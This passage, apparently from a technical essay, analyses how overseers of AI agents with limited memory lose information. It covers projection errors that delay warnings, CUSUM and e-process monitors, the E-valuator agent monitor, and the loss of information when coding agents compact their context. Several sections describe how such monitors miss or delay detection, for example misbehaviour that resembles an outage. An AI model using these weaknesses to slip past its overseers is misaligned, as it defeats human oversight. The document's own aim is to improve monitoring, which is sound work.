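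The overseer needs a source of randomness to ignore 99 out of 100 contrary tosses without counting them, since counting takes memory states. In *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, Hellman and Cover (1971) proved that for any memory size, there are problems where every deterministic rule of that size is close to guessing, while a random rule with two memory states is almost always right. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz bound how much randomness helps for particular coins. If one coin lands heads 99.9% of the time and the other 40%, each extra memory state eventually divides the lowest achievable error by about 39 with randomness, but by at most 2.3 without it.

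A clock helps even more. In a scheme that Cover published in 1969, the overseer alternates between blocks of tosses in which it looks for an unbroken run of heads and blocks in which it looks for an unbroken run of tails, and it changes its guess only when it finds one. The blocks slowly lengthen, at a rate that makes misleading runs occur only finitely often while correct ones keep occurring. The error goes to zero with just four memory states. But the overseer must know how many tosses have passed, and storing that number takes ever more memory. In a critique of this literature, Chandrasekaran complained that hidden memory or degraded performance "creeps into almost all the suggested procedures". An overseer that reads timestamps from its logs has such a clock without using its own memory.

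### Harder questions need more memory

When an overseer with n memory states wants to estimate a coin's bias rather than choose between two values, the best mean squared error it can achieve is of order 1/n. If it could store n estimates and simply round the true bias to the nearest one, the error would be of order 1/n², but *Estimating a Probability Using Finite Memory* proves that no rule achieves this for every bias. Having 100 times as many states therefore makes the error 100 times smaller instead of 10,000 times smaller. More of the error comes from having to update in coarse steps than from rounding, which the paper concludes "is not the most serious consequence" of finite memory.

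When evidence bears on many facts at once, too little memory can make learning impractically slow. Suppose there are d unknown yes-or-no facts, and each reading picks a random subset and reveals whether an odd number of them are true. An overseer that stores about d² bits can solve the resulting equations after roughly d readings. Berg and colleagues describe a theorem by Raz that an overseer with fewer than d²/25 bits needs at least 2^(d/25) readings, whatever projection it uses. For 1,000 facts, an overseer with fewer than 40,000 bits would need at least a trillion readings, while one with a million bits would need about a thousand.

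### Why a good rule looks biased

An overseer that rarely leaves its end states will seem stubborn. Suppose it starts in the middle of five memory states, with δ at 0.01, and sees four heads followed by four tails. The exact posterior is even, but the first two heads take the overseer to the top state, and there is a 96% chance that it then ignores all four tails. If the tails had come first, it would probably have ended in the bottom state, so two such overseers can see the same tosses in different orders and reach opposite conclusions.

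*Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014) develops a general theory of this behaviour. A decision-maker with a finite number of memory states receives readings until the process stops, which happens with a fixed chance in each period, and then makes a choice whose payoff depends on the truth. Wilson analyses the best rule as an equilibrium of a game in which a new player runs each memory state in each period, knowing the current state but not how the decision-maker reached it. The best rule can produce stickiness, confirmation bias and belief polarisation, in which the same evidence moves people's beliefs further apart, so these habits are not proof of careless reasoning.

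How stubborn the overseer should be depends on how much evidence it expects. For the two coins and five memory states, the best δ is about 0.15 if the process lasts 100 tosses on average, which gives an error of about 0.23. If it lasts 10,000 tosses, the best δ is about 0.015 and the error is about 0.17. Stubbornness is also less useful if the coin can change. With two memory states, δ doesn't affect the long-run error for a static coin, so the overseer should react to every toss if someone might swap the coin.

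Limited memory can also produce the opposite bias. Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2020), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, consider someone who estimates an unknown average and makes a new forecast after every reading. They see the current reading exactly, but can recall their previous estimate only through noise. A limit on the information that memory can carry from one period to the next sets the amount of noise. If the starting belief and the readings both have variance 1, the variance of the belief follows

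before a reading: Σ = (1 − λ) + λ · σ²
after a reading: σ² = Σ / (Σ + 1)

where λ is the precision of memory, with 1 meaning perfect recall. Without perfect recall, Σ settles at √(1 − λ) instead of going to zero. With λ = 0.99, memory carries 2.3 nats per period and σ² settles at 1/11, which a person with perfect memory would reach after ten readings. Doubling the information to 4.6 nats raises the equivalent number of readings from ten to 100.

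With λ = 0.99, the weight of each reading falls by 10% per period, so the forecaster gives too much weight to recent news even though the average never changes. An earlier remedy for overconfidence, which treated static facts as if they could change, had a similar effect, but here forgetting is part of the best use of a noisy memory.

Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues compared their theory with a laboratory experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, in which people watched a series of numbers and forecast the next ones. People overreacted to the latest number, most of all when successive numbers were unrelated. According to the theory, this happens because a surprising number also shifts the forecaster's estimate of the long-run average, and that estimate matters most when the series returns to the average quickly. With parameters chosen to fit the one-step forecasts, the theory also roughly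 reproduced the size of the overreaction two, five and ten steps ahead. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues could not use the data to separate the precision of memory from people's initial uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people remembered.

### How people revise their beliefs

Psychologists have long studied order effects without assuming that people use their memory optimally. In 1992, Hogarth and Einhorn proposed that people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new item. Favourable evidence closes part of the gap between the belief and certainty, and unfavourable evidence removes part of the belief. Suppose that part is always half. A belief of 0.5 rises to 0.75 after favourable evidence, then falls to 0.375 after unfavourable evidence. In the reverse order, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The latest item has the most influence, which psychologists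 call a recency effect. If all the evidence points the same way, the order makes no difference.

The theory predicts that people who report a belief after every item will show recency when the evidence is mixed, giving more weight to later items. If people report only at the end of a short series of simple items, it predicts that early items will count most, because people adjust an overall first impression.

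Later experiments support the step-by-step prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found a recency effect when the evidence was mixed, and a larger one when the items differed more in strength. The effect persisted after training designed to help people with the task. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, the route and the identification signal. They learned how reliable the clues were from examples, but the order of the clues still affected their beliefs.

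People also simplify their beliefs when they learn how a system works. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017) asked participants to work out which parts of a small system cause others to switch on. Participants fixed some parts on or off, watched the rest, and repeatedly reported their current model of the causal links. Three parts allow 25 possible models, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281, so keeping a probability for each soon becomes impractical. Bramley and colleagues propose that people keep only one model and revise it by adding, removing or reversing a link while taking the rest for granted. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea.

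This simplifies the belief much more than ADF does. It discards all models but one, and since Bayes' rule can't restore a discarded hypothesis, the learner can change its belief only by trying out nearby models.

An earlier paper, *Staying afloat on Neurath's boat* (2015), reported two experiments with systems of three and four parts. Participants were broadly successful, but each judgement depended heavily on the one before, and they did badly when parts often switched on by themselves. The 2017 paper analysed three experiments and compared its account, local revision, with two others. In one, people add links from the part they switched on to any part that then activates. In the other, based on work by Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), people keep a hypothesis while it fits and draw a new one from the posterior when it fails. All three accounts predicted individual judgements much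 better than ideal Bayesian learning did. Local revision fit best overall, but participants varied a lot, and the link-adding rule was a strong competitor.

### Telling limited memory from approximate updating

Good use of limited memory and approximate updating can both produce stickiness, so stickiness alone can't distinguish them. Order effects can distinguish specific rules. After four heads and then four tails, the plain five-state counter ends in the bottom state, because it discards the last two heads but counts every tail. The rule with δ at 0.01 probably stays at the top. Which evidence optimal memory favours depends on the task. Wilson's decision-maker, who makes one choice at the end, favours early evidence, while the forecaster of Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues, who is penalised for errors in every period, favours recent evidence. A researcher therefore has to know the task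 before deriving a prediction.

Changing the task is a better test. If people use their memory optimally, they should become more stubborn when they expect a longer series, and their biases should change with the consequences of errors. ADF makes no such adjustment, because each projection depends only on the current belief and the belief family. In the forecasting experiment, overreaction varied with the type of series, which counts against any rule with fixed weights but not against every approximate rule.

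Showing people the full record is another way to test whether recency effects come from limited memory or from approximate updating. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues predict no recency effect when people see all the data at once, since nothing then depends on memory. But someone who has all the data and works through it one item at a time, adjusting their beliefs after each, could still show one. The plane experiments suggest that approximate updating is the cause, since two clues are easy to remember. If so, giving an overseer the full record will not remove the order effect unless the overseer also changes how it combines the evidence.

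## When does a small error in belief cause a wrong decision?

An overseer uses its beliefs to decide, for instance, whether to pause an agent, order an inspection or do nothing. KL divergence does not measure how errors in those beliefs affect the decision. It weights each hypothesis by its exact probability, so an error about an unlikely hypothesis adds little to the total, even if that hypothesis is the one the overseer is meant to detect.

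### A late warning

Suppose the exact probability that an agent is dangerous is 0.01, and a projection cuts it to 0.001. The error is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

Suppose the agent is dangerous, and each later reading is 1.1 times as likely if it is dangerous as if it is safe. Each reading multiplies both the exact odds and the stored odds by 1.1, so their ratio stays at 10.1. The stored belief therefore reaches any fixed threshold ln 10.1 / ln 1.1 ≈ 24 readings late. An overseer that acts at a probability of 50% would act after 49 readings with the exact belief and after 73 with the stored one.

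| Exact probability | Stored probability | Error (nats) | Delay (readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.014 | 3–4 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 24 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00014 | 24 |

The first two rows have the same divergence but very different delays, and the last two have the same delay even though one divergence is a hundred times the other. The delay also depends on later evidence. If each reading had a likelihood ratio of 9, the overseer in the second row would be delayed by only about one reading, but a hypothesis pruned to zero would never reach the threshold.

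Repeated projection can do more harm even when each error is smaller. Suppose an overseer stores probabilities as whole percentages and starts with a 1% probability that the agent is dangerous. The first reading raises this to 1.10%, and projection returns it to 1%, an error of 0.00005 nats. The same happens at every later reading, so the overseer stays at 1% forever. Even where a bound on the average accumulated error holds, it does little to rule out this failure, because runs with a dangerous agent make up only 1% of the average.

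### Judging a projection by its decisions

In the original alarm example, projection introduced an error of 0.090 nats after the first alarm. Suppose that pausing the agent carries a loss of 0.3 and leaving an off-task agent running carries a loss of 1, so the overseer should pause whenever the probability of A (off-task) exceeds 0.3. That probability is 0.357 under both the exact and stored beliefs. If the overseer has to decide immediately, it pauses either way and the projection does no harm.

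The same projection causes a loss if the overseer can check the log first. When the log proves faulty, the exact probability falls to 0.10 and the agent should keep running, but the stored probability remains 0.357, so the overseer pauses it. This loses 0.2 in 35.7% of cases, an expected loss of 0.07. If the loss from pausing were 0.6 instead, the overseer would leave the agent running whether or not the log was faulty, and the projection would again cause no loss.

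In *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (partially observable decision processes), Poupart and Boutilier proposed choosing projections on this basis. They illustrate this with a factory in which one machine, possibly faulty, stamps four parts. An operator then decides whether to process or reject each of the first two parts, and whether to process the last two together. Processing two faulty parts together carries a penalty of 2,000, because it may destroy a second machine.

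If the stamping machine has a 50% chance of being faulty, the first two parts are strongly correlated and the last two are barely correlated.

| Correlation dropped | Error (nats) | Loss in expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Between parts 1 and 2 | 0.127 | 0 |
| Between parts 3 and 4 | 0.00004 | 1.0 |

The correlation between the first two parts doesn't affect what the factory should do, because each decision about them depends on only one part. The correlation between the last two matters because the penalty of 2,000 applies when both are faulty. The exact probability of that is 0.625%. Treating the two parts as independent lowers it to 0.5625%, which raises the apparent value of processing them from 2.3 to 3.55. Rejecting them is worth 3.3, so the factory processes them when it should reject them. An overseer that could keep only one correlation, and chose it by minimising KL divergence,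 would keep the one between the first two parts and make this mistake. Poupart and Boutilier also tried 1,000 randomly generated starting beliefs, and keeping only that correlation led to a wrong action in 520 of them.

Their general method starts from a planning problem that someone has already solved. The solution is a list of plans, each with its expected reward in every state. The overseer averages these rewards over its belief and follows the plan with the highest average. For each plan, the method finds its "switch set", the other plans that a projection could make the overseer choose when that plan is best. Let B be the largest reward that any such switch could lose in any state. If a reward one step later is worth β times as much as one now, then projecting at every step loses at most

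B / (1 − β)

This bound is pessimistic because it assumes the worst switch at every step. A tighter bound accounts for how an overseer that has switched plans may switch again at the next projection. It compares the rewards of every sequence of actions that could result with those of the best plan.

The method chooses a projection by first treating all variables as independent, then repeatedly restoring the correlation that most reduces the bound. In the factory, before the machine stamped part 4, the method kept the correlation between part 3 and the machine's fault, because that fault would make parts 3 and 4 correlated. Once both parts existed, it kept the correlation between them. It never stored a joint distribution over more than two variables, and every decision was optimal.

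Finding the switch sets can multiply the time needed to solve the planning problem by the number of plans. Poupart and Boutilier reduced this time in *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs* by looking at the direction of the error. If projection changes the belief by a vector d, and two plans differ in reward by a vector r, then the difference in their expected reward changes by d · r. When the two vectors are perpendicular, even a large error leaves that difference unchanged. Their method ran up to 100 times faster and gave similar decisions, but its bounds were looser.

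Both methods require a solved planning problem, which is difficult to get when monitoring a complicated AI system. They also prevent errors only in the decisions included in that problem. A designer who didn't foresee the log check would have no reason to keep the correlation that check depends on.

### What a summary has to predict

An overseer can also make good decisions without storing a belief about the hidden state. In *Value-directed Compression of POMDPs*, Poupart and Boutilier observe that a compression does not affect decisions if it still predicts future reward accurately. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) turn a similar idea into a test for any summary of the past, whether or not it is a probability distribution.

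A summary passes the test exactly if, for every possible action, it predicts two things as well as the full history does:

- the expected immediate reward
- the probabilities of its own next value

The second condition ensures that the summary will still be good enough at the next step. A summary also meets this condition if it predicts the next observation as well as the full history does, and if the overseer can update it using only the old summary, the latest action and the new observation. These two requirements are easier to check but stricter than necessary. For example, if a system has two independent parts and only the first affects the reward, a record of the first part's state meets the second condition even though it can't predict what the second part will do.

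One of their examples is a machine that wears out at random and whose condition can be seen only by inspecting it. The overseer needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then. Those two values are enough even if the overseer doesn't know how fast the machine wears out, which it would need to know to compute a belief.

An approximate summary may mispredict the immediate reward by up to ε and the distribution of its own next value by up to δ. If the overseer follows the policy that looks best given the summary, its loss compared with the best policy based on the full history is at most

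2 · (ε + β · ρ · δ) / (1 − β)

where ρ measures how strongly future reward depends on the summary's next value. If δ is a total absolute difference, ρ is half the gap between the highest and lowest future rewards that the overseer computes from its summaries. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.1 out of a possible 10.

The limits on ε and δ must hold for every history and every action. Subramanian and colleagues train summaries by reducing prediction errors on data. A low average error in training doesn't show that these limits hold, because histories that lead to a rare disaster may hardly appear in the data.

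The theorem also covers stored beliefs. If the total absolute difference between a stored belief and the exact posterior never exceeds ε, the bound on the loss is proportional to ε/(1 − β)². This improves on an earlier result by a factor of 1/(1 − β), but it is still weak for patient overseers. With β = 0.99, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless ε is below a few thousandths. Knowing the actual decisions helps so much because a general bound on lost reward, based only on distance, has to hold for the worst decision problem.

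Results on forgetting can also apply to such summaries. Wolfe, James and Singh (2008), in *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, extend Boyen and Koller's bound to an overseer that stores predictions of future observations instead of a belief. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) shows that an overseer can make near-optimal decisions from a window of recent observations and actions if the exact filter forgets its starting belief well enough.

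### From projection error to decision loss

Zhou, Fu and Marcus, in *A Density Projection Approach to Dimension Reduction for Continuous-State POMDPs*, give a bound for an overseer that projects in the usual way, by minimising D(p‖q) over an exponential family. It plans as if its projected beliefs were exact and tries to minimise cost. The bound uses three numbers:

- ε₁ is the most that one projection can change the expected immediate cost of any action.
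- ε₂ is the most that the lowest achievable long-run cost can differ between two beliefs whose immediate costs are as close as a projected update and an exact one.
- ε₃ is the same limit for the long-run cost of any fixed policy.

The extra cost of acting on projected beliefs is then at most

[2ε₁ + β · (ε₂ + ε₃)] / (1 − β)

With β = 0.9, ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = ε₃ = 0.05, this is 1.1. The overseer uses KL divergence to choose the projection, but KL divergence doesn't appear in the formula. Pinsker's inequality partly links the two. If no projection loses more than D nats, ε₁ is at most √(D/2) times the range of the costs. For the 0.014 nats in the first example and costs between 0 and 1, that limit is 0.084, but the largest possible change is 0.009.

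The other two numbers are harder to control. In the alarm example, replacing the exact belief with the factored one doesn't change the expected immediate cost of pausing or of not pausing, so this projection adds nothing to ε₁. But if a log check comes next, the best achievable cost is 0.23 under the exact belief and 0.30 under the factored one, so ε₂ would have to be at least 0.07. The theorem is therefore informative only if someone can show separately that beliefs with similar immediate costs also have similar future costs.

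Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a shop that decides when to reorder using noisy readings of its stock level. They compared a policy that stored a Gaussian belief about the stock with one that treated the average estimate as the true level and one that considered only the next period's cost. At the highest noise level, the Gaussian policy's average cost was 5.3% above what the shop could achieve if it saw its stock perfectly, compared with 6.0% for the policy that used only the average estimate and 99.9% for the policy that looked only one period ahead. Storing the uncertainty as well as the average therefore reduced the excess cost by less than one percentage point in this problem, while planning further ahead reduced it far more.

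### Warning without a full belief

An overseer that only has to raise a warning may not need a posterior at all. Take the simple sensor whose alarm sounds in 10% of readings if the agent is on task and 90% if it is off task. Let Lₜ be the likelihood ratio of reading t, which is 9 for an alarm and 1/9 for silence. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test stores one number:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln Lₜ)

The CUSUM test tracks a score S that starts at zero, and it gives a warning when S reaches a threshold h. S is the strongest evidence, in nats, that the agent went off task at some point in the past and has stayed off task since. Because S can't fall below zero, evidence from a long quiet period doesn't keep accumulating and delay a later warning. An overseer that wrongly assumes the agent never changes might start with a probability of 0.01 that the agent is off task. After 100 silent readings, it would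 need more than 100 alarms to raise that probability to 50%, while the CUSUM test with h = ln 10,000 would need five to give a warning.

While the agent is on task, the average wait for a false warning is at least eʰ readings, here 10,000. During this time, the sum of the likelihood ratios for every possible starting time of the change grows by an average of one per reading, so it takes at least eʰ readings on average to reach eʰ. The test tracks only the largest ratio in the sum, which can't reach eʰ before the sum does.

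| Actual share of readings with an alarm | Average wait for a warning (readings) |
|---|---|
| 10% (on task, as the test assumes) | 83,000 |
| 20% | 2,265 |
| 40% | 74 |
| 60% | 16 |
| 90% (off task, as the test assumes) | 6 |

The test is slow to detect a problem that raises the alarm rate less than the designer expected. The 60% row could also describe the earlier network outage, with the agent on task throughout. In that case, the guarantee of 10,000 readings doesn't apply because the assumed 10% rate is wrong, and the overseer can't tell from the warning whether the agent or the network caused it.

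Even when its assumptions hold, a CUSUM test will eventually give a false warning. An e-process can limit the chance of ever giving one. It is a running score that is never negative. If nothing is wrong (the "null hypothesis"), the score's expected value is at most 1 whenever the overseer stops, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary p-values, which lose their guarantee if the overseer keeps checking and stops when the result looks interesting.

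The simplest e-process is the product of the likelihood ratios. When the agent is on task, the next reading multiplies this product by 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1 on average. To keep the lifetime chance of a false warning below 1%, the overseer waits until the product reaches 100 before warning, which happens at the third reading if the first three are all alarms.

This product has no floor, so after 100 silent readings it has the same problem as the static belief. The overseer can instead spread its allowance over all possible starting times, for example by giving a change at reading k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). The weighted total is still an e-process, but it takes longer to detect late changes. After a million readings, the overseer needs about 15 alarms in a row instead of three or four. A CUSUM test would still react as quickly as it did at the start, but it doesn't limit the chance of ever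 giving a false warning.

Projection errors affect the two sides of the likelihood ratio differently. The denominator is the forecast of the next reading when nothing is wrong, and it has to be correct. If that forecast depends on a hidden state, the overseer needs an accurate belief after all. The numerator can be any forecast q made before the reading arrives, because the expected ratio under a correct denominator f₀ is Σ f₀ · (q/f₀) = 1. An overseer can therefore use a crude, projected belief about what a misbehaving agent would do without causing more false warnings. It only loses speed. If f₁ is the true distribution of the next reading, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

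D(f₁‖f₀) − D(f₁‖q)

Here KL divergence between forecasts does measure something the overseer cares about, because it determines how quickly evidence builds up.

If the designer isn't sure of the denominator, the test can allow a range of models. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires the limit on false warnings to hold for every process consistent with the model. A model that allowed for outages would prevent false warnings about them, but the test would then miss misbehaviour that looks like an outage.

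The probability that the agent is off task depends on its starting value as well as the score. If the product of likelihood ratios reaches 100, that probability is 50% if it started at 1%, but only 9% if it started at 0.1%. A low score isn't evidence of safety, because a score that always equals 1 is a valid e-process and never detects anything.

### Tests on AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI systems. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes so that an auditor can choose each new test based on earlier results and stop at any time while still controlling the false-alarm rate.

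*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents while they work. A second model, the verifier, scores the agent's progress after each action. A statistical test then uses the scores so far to predict whether the final answer will be wrong, with the null hypothesis that it will be right. Nobody knows the true distributions of the scores, so the method trains a simple classifier at each step to estimate the likelihood ratio.

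With estimated ratios, the threshold of 1/α no longer guarantees the limit on false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues instead record the highest score of each successful run in a separate calibration set, and set the threshold from those values. This restores the guarantee if new successful runs resemble the calibration runs. With the settings in their experiments, however, a 1% limit on false alarms requires at least 765 successful calibration runs, and a 0.1% limit requires more than 10,000.

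They tested the method on six sets of mathematics and question-answering problems, with three agents. It kept false alarms within the chosen limit throughout. On one set of questions, with a limit of 40%, the results were:

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Estimated ratios with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier scores | 60% | 84% |
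| Verifier scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs that looked likely to fail kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

A 40% limit may be acceptable for deciding whether to abandon a maths problem, but not for interrupting an agent that runs for months. The experiments also concern wrong answers, and Sadhuka and colleagues leave detecting harmful behaviour to future work. They note that a user could swap the two hypotheses and limit missed failures instead. For harmful behaviour, the calibration set would then have to consist of harmful runs, and the guarantee would cover only new harmful runs that resemble them.

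## Do language models that keep running summaries lose information in this way?

An AI agent that works for hours has the same storage problem as an overseer. It calls a language model repeatedly, and each call can take in only a limited amount of text, known as the context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes what popular coding agents do when the record of a task approaches this limit. OpenAI's Codex counts tokens (words or pieces of words) and, shortly before the window is full, sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it. The summary then replaces the conversation in every later call. Engineers call this compaction. Google's Gemini CLI has the model write a structured summary, and Anthropic's Claude Code first tries steps that need less computation, such as shortening long tool outputs.

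The next compaction starts from the previous summary plus whatever has happened since. The agent therefore keeps a running summary, and a mistake in one version becomes part of the input to the next. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

The full record usually still exists on disk, so an agent could summarise it afresh before every step, much as EP revisits old evidence, but this is expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 once with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 at mid-2026 prices and take about 26 minutes.

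### A projection with no belief family

Here the agent is the overseer, and the hidden state is whatever it can't currently observe about the code, application or person it is working with. Compaction resembles the ADF loop, with the summary as the stored belief.

But summarising works very differently from projection. An ADF overseer's fixed belief family determines in advance which averages will survive. A summary has a length limit, but what the model keeps can change from one rewrite to the next. The model also doesn't minimise any divergence, so there is no reason to expect its summary to be the closest possible for its length.

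A text summary can preserve correlations that a factored belief can't. After the first alarm in the static example, a summary could record that either the agent or the log was probably at fault, but not both. But a model might also add events that never happened to its summary, and no formula predicts those errors the way one does for the distortion from projection.

Omitting a detail from a summary is closer to discarding the evidence and returning to the starting belief than to pruning a hypothesis. If a summary leaves out a customer's unusual request, the model falls back on whatever it would normally assume rather than treating the request as impossible.

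The earlier bounds on accumulated error don't apply directly to such a process, because they require a limit on the error each step adds and a proof that old errors shrink. Information theory gives a lower limit on the loss, but only experiments can show how much agents lose in practice.

### How much a short text has to lose

*KVMem* (2026), a paper on storing agents' working material, gives the basic argument. Two different records can produce the same summary. If a later question has a different answer for each record, an agent with only the summary can't always answer it correctly.

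Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, put a number on this. Let B be the number of bits the summary can hold, M the number of possible answers, and H the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before anyone reads the summary. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

chance of a wrong answer ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ M

If the answer is a four-digit number and all values are equally likely, both H and log₂ M are 13.3. A five-bit summary will then lead to a wrong answer at least 55% of the time. The limit holds for any form of memory, including the internal memory a model uses while generating text.

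This limit is far too generous for an agent that doesn't know what it will need later. Suppose the record contains twelve unrelated four-digit numbers, and a later question will ask for one of them. A writer who knows the question needs 13.3 bits, while a writer who doesn't needs about 159 bits to be sure of answering it. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate the extra bits needed as the uncertainty about the question, which is 3.6 bits here, but the actual difference is 146 bits.

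Tirmazi and colleagues handle questions that are unknown when the summary is written by treating compaction as a message between two people. Alice has the full record and sends Bob one message of limited length. Bob then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. The shortest summary that answers a set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does the same, which means existing results about communication also apply to summaries.

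One of their examples is an agent that records which software packages a project uses. Later, someone asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with security flaws. If that list could name any package, the summary has to identify every package the project uses. Identifying 100 packages out of a million takes about 1,470 bits, compared with about 2,000 for a plain list, so summarising saves little.

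Tirmazi and colleagues also tested how well a commercial system uses its available space. They put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that it would later be asked only whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were wrong almost as often as random guesses would be. A Bloom filter, a compact table of bits designed for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size. Using a control experiment, the researchers traced the errors to information lost in compaction.

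The summary could therefore have held much more of the useful information than it did. The comparison may still be unfair to the service, because a language model might not be able to decode a Bloom filter placed in its context. Tirmazi and colleagues leave that question open.

### Updating a summary after every step

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, tested a process that follows the ADF loop more closely than commercial compaction does. At each step, the model receives its previous summary, its last action and the result, and writes a new summary of what it knows. It then chooses its next action using only that summary. Recursive Bayesian updating inspired the design.

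The first version of the paper appeared in December 2025, when the three models it tested were still widely used. The models worked on 40 tasks in each of five settings: two code-breaking games (Wordle and Mastermind), two question games (Twenty Questions and Guess My City), and diagnosing a customer's technical problem. Lidayan and colleagues compared each model's success with its success when it could see the full history.

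| Model | Largest fall in success | Average summary length at step 20, as a share of the full history |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 50% | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 52% |

These are each model's worst results across the five settings, so typical losses were smaller. With only 40 tasks per setting, each success rate is also uncertain by several percentage points.

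Lidayan and colleagues also tested whether writing summaries distracted the models by letting them write summaries while keeping the full history in view. In the settings with a large loss, the models generally did better this way than with the summary alone, which suggests that missing or wrong information caused the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have lost less partly because it compressed less. In the two question games, it copied every answer word for word, and its summaries grew longer than the history.

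The summaries often left something out or contained an error, and later summaries repeated the mistake. Some errors came from faulty reasoning, as when a model wrongly concluded that a secret code couldn't contain repeated characters. Others were incorrect records of earlier steps. Errors were most common in Wordle and Mastermind, where each new clue has to fit with all the earlier ones.

The models corrected a mistake when a new observation contradicted it, but the correction could come too late. A Wordle player has only six guesses, and wasting one on a false belief may lose the game. With the full history, a model could notice the mistake sooner and work out the correct belief from all the clues.

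### Training a model to write better summaries

Lidayan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write more informative summaries. The model wrote several versions of an update from the same starting point, and a grader rewarded the better ones. In a programming task, the grade was the probability the model assigned to the user's latest message, given the old summary, the model's last action and the new summary. This training is a little closer to ADF because it gives the update step a measurable aim. But the grade measures only how well the summary captures the newest evidence, not whether it keeps older information.

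For a code-breaking game, they could grade each summary exactly by comparing it with the set of characters still possible in each position. The grader stopped at the first incorrect summary in a game, so that the model wouldn't be penalised for errors carried over from earlier summaries. The training therefore targeted the error made at each step, and only indirectly the accumulated error.

In the programming task, the agent could ask a simulated user up to ten questions before submitting its code.

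| Training | Share of tests passed | Share of tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 51.9% | 39.3% |
| Summaries, no grading | 45.5% | 31.4% |
| Summaries with grading | 47.9% | 35.6% |

Lidayan and colleagues report that grading cut the gap, measured relative to the model with the full history, from 21% to 8%. Their detailed results show it falling from 12% to 8% for tests passed and from 20% to 9% for tasks fully solved. In the code-breaking game, the graded model averaged 9.0 wrong guesses, compared with 9.7 for the model with the full history and 10.8 without grading. So a good summary can be as useful as the whole record, at least for a short game with a simple hidden state. None of the tests ran for more than 20 steps.

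Heavy compression still causes trouble for newer, much stronger models. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) reduced the accumulated context of search, coding and office tasks to 10% of its length, and current models scored between 46.0% and 68.5%, averaging 56.7%. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found much less harm in ordinary use. For two leading models with million-token context windows, results hardly changed whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Saving the full text to a file before each compaction didn't consistently help. Both findings can be true if most long tasks rarely depend on early details, or if the agent can find those details again in the files it is working on.

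### Summaries of summaries

Colaco and Lahjouji predicted that the error would grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions. They tested this using a document with twelve facts spread among other text. A model read the document in chunks, periodically overwrote its notes with a new summary, and had to recall all the facts at the end. A second version kept every chunk in an archive and retrieved the relevant ones when asked a question.

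The archive version recalled about 95% of the facts however often compaction happened. With summaries, recall was between 33% and 56%, and lowest when compaction was most frequent. Twelve short facts would fit in a few lines, so the model probably lost many of them because it had no indication that they would matter, rather than for lack of space. The archive held the whole document, so the comparison shows the value of keeping the evidence more than that of a particular way to compress it.

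The results don't clearly show faster-than-linear growth, since the model lost around half the facts even when it compacted least often. There is also reason to expect slower-than-linear growth. If each round preserves the same share s of the remaining facts, the share lost after k rounds is 1 − sᵏ, and each round loses fewer facts than the one before. The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is tiny by current standards, so the recall figures are weak evidence about the models in today's agents.

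Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested whether instructions survive repeated summarising. They placed 20 unusual project requirements, such as a limit of seven retries where three would be normal, in a simulated conversation of 88 turns. They then had a model summarise the conversation, added more work, and summarised the result again.

| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Requirements preserved |
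|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9× | 91% |
| 2 | 17× | 62% |
| 3 | 31× | 46% |

The second round preserved 68% of what the first had left, and the third preserved 74% of what remained after that. But total compression rose with each round, so repetition may not have caused the loss. A single summary at 31× compression might have lost just as much. In Zahn and Chana's own single-pass tests on lists of facts, Claude Opus answered 80% of questions correctly after 2× compression, 45% after 5× and 15% after 10×. To isolate the effect of repetition, a test would have to compare one round of summarizing with several rounds that reach the same total compression.

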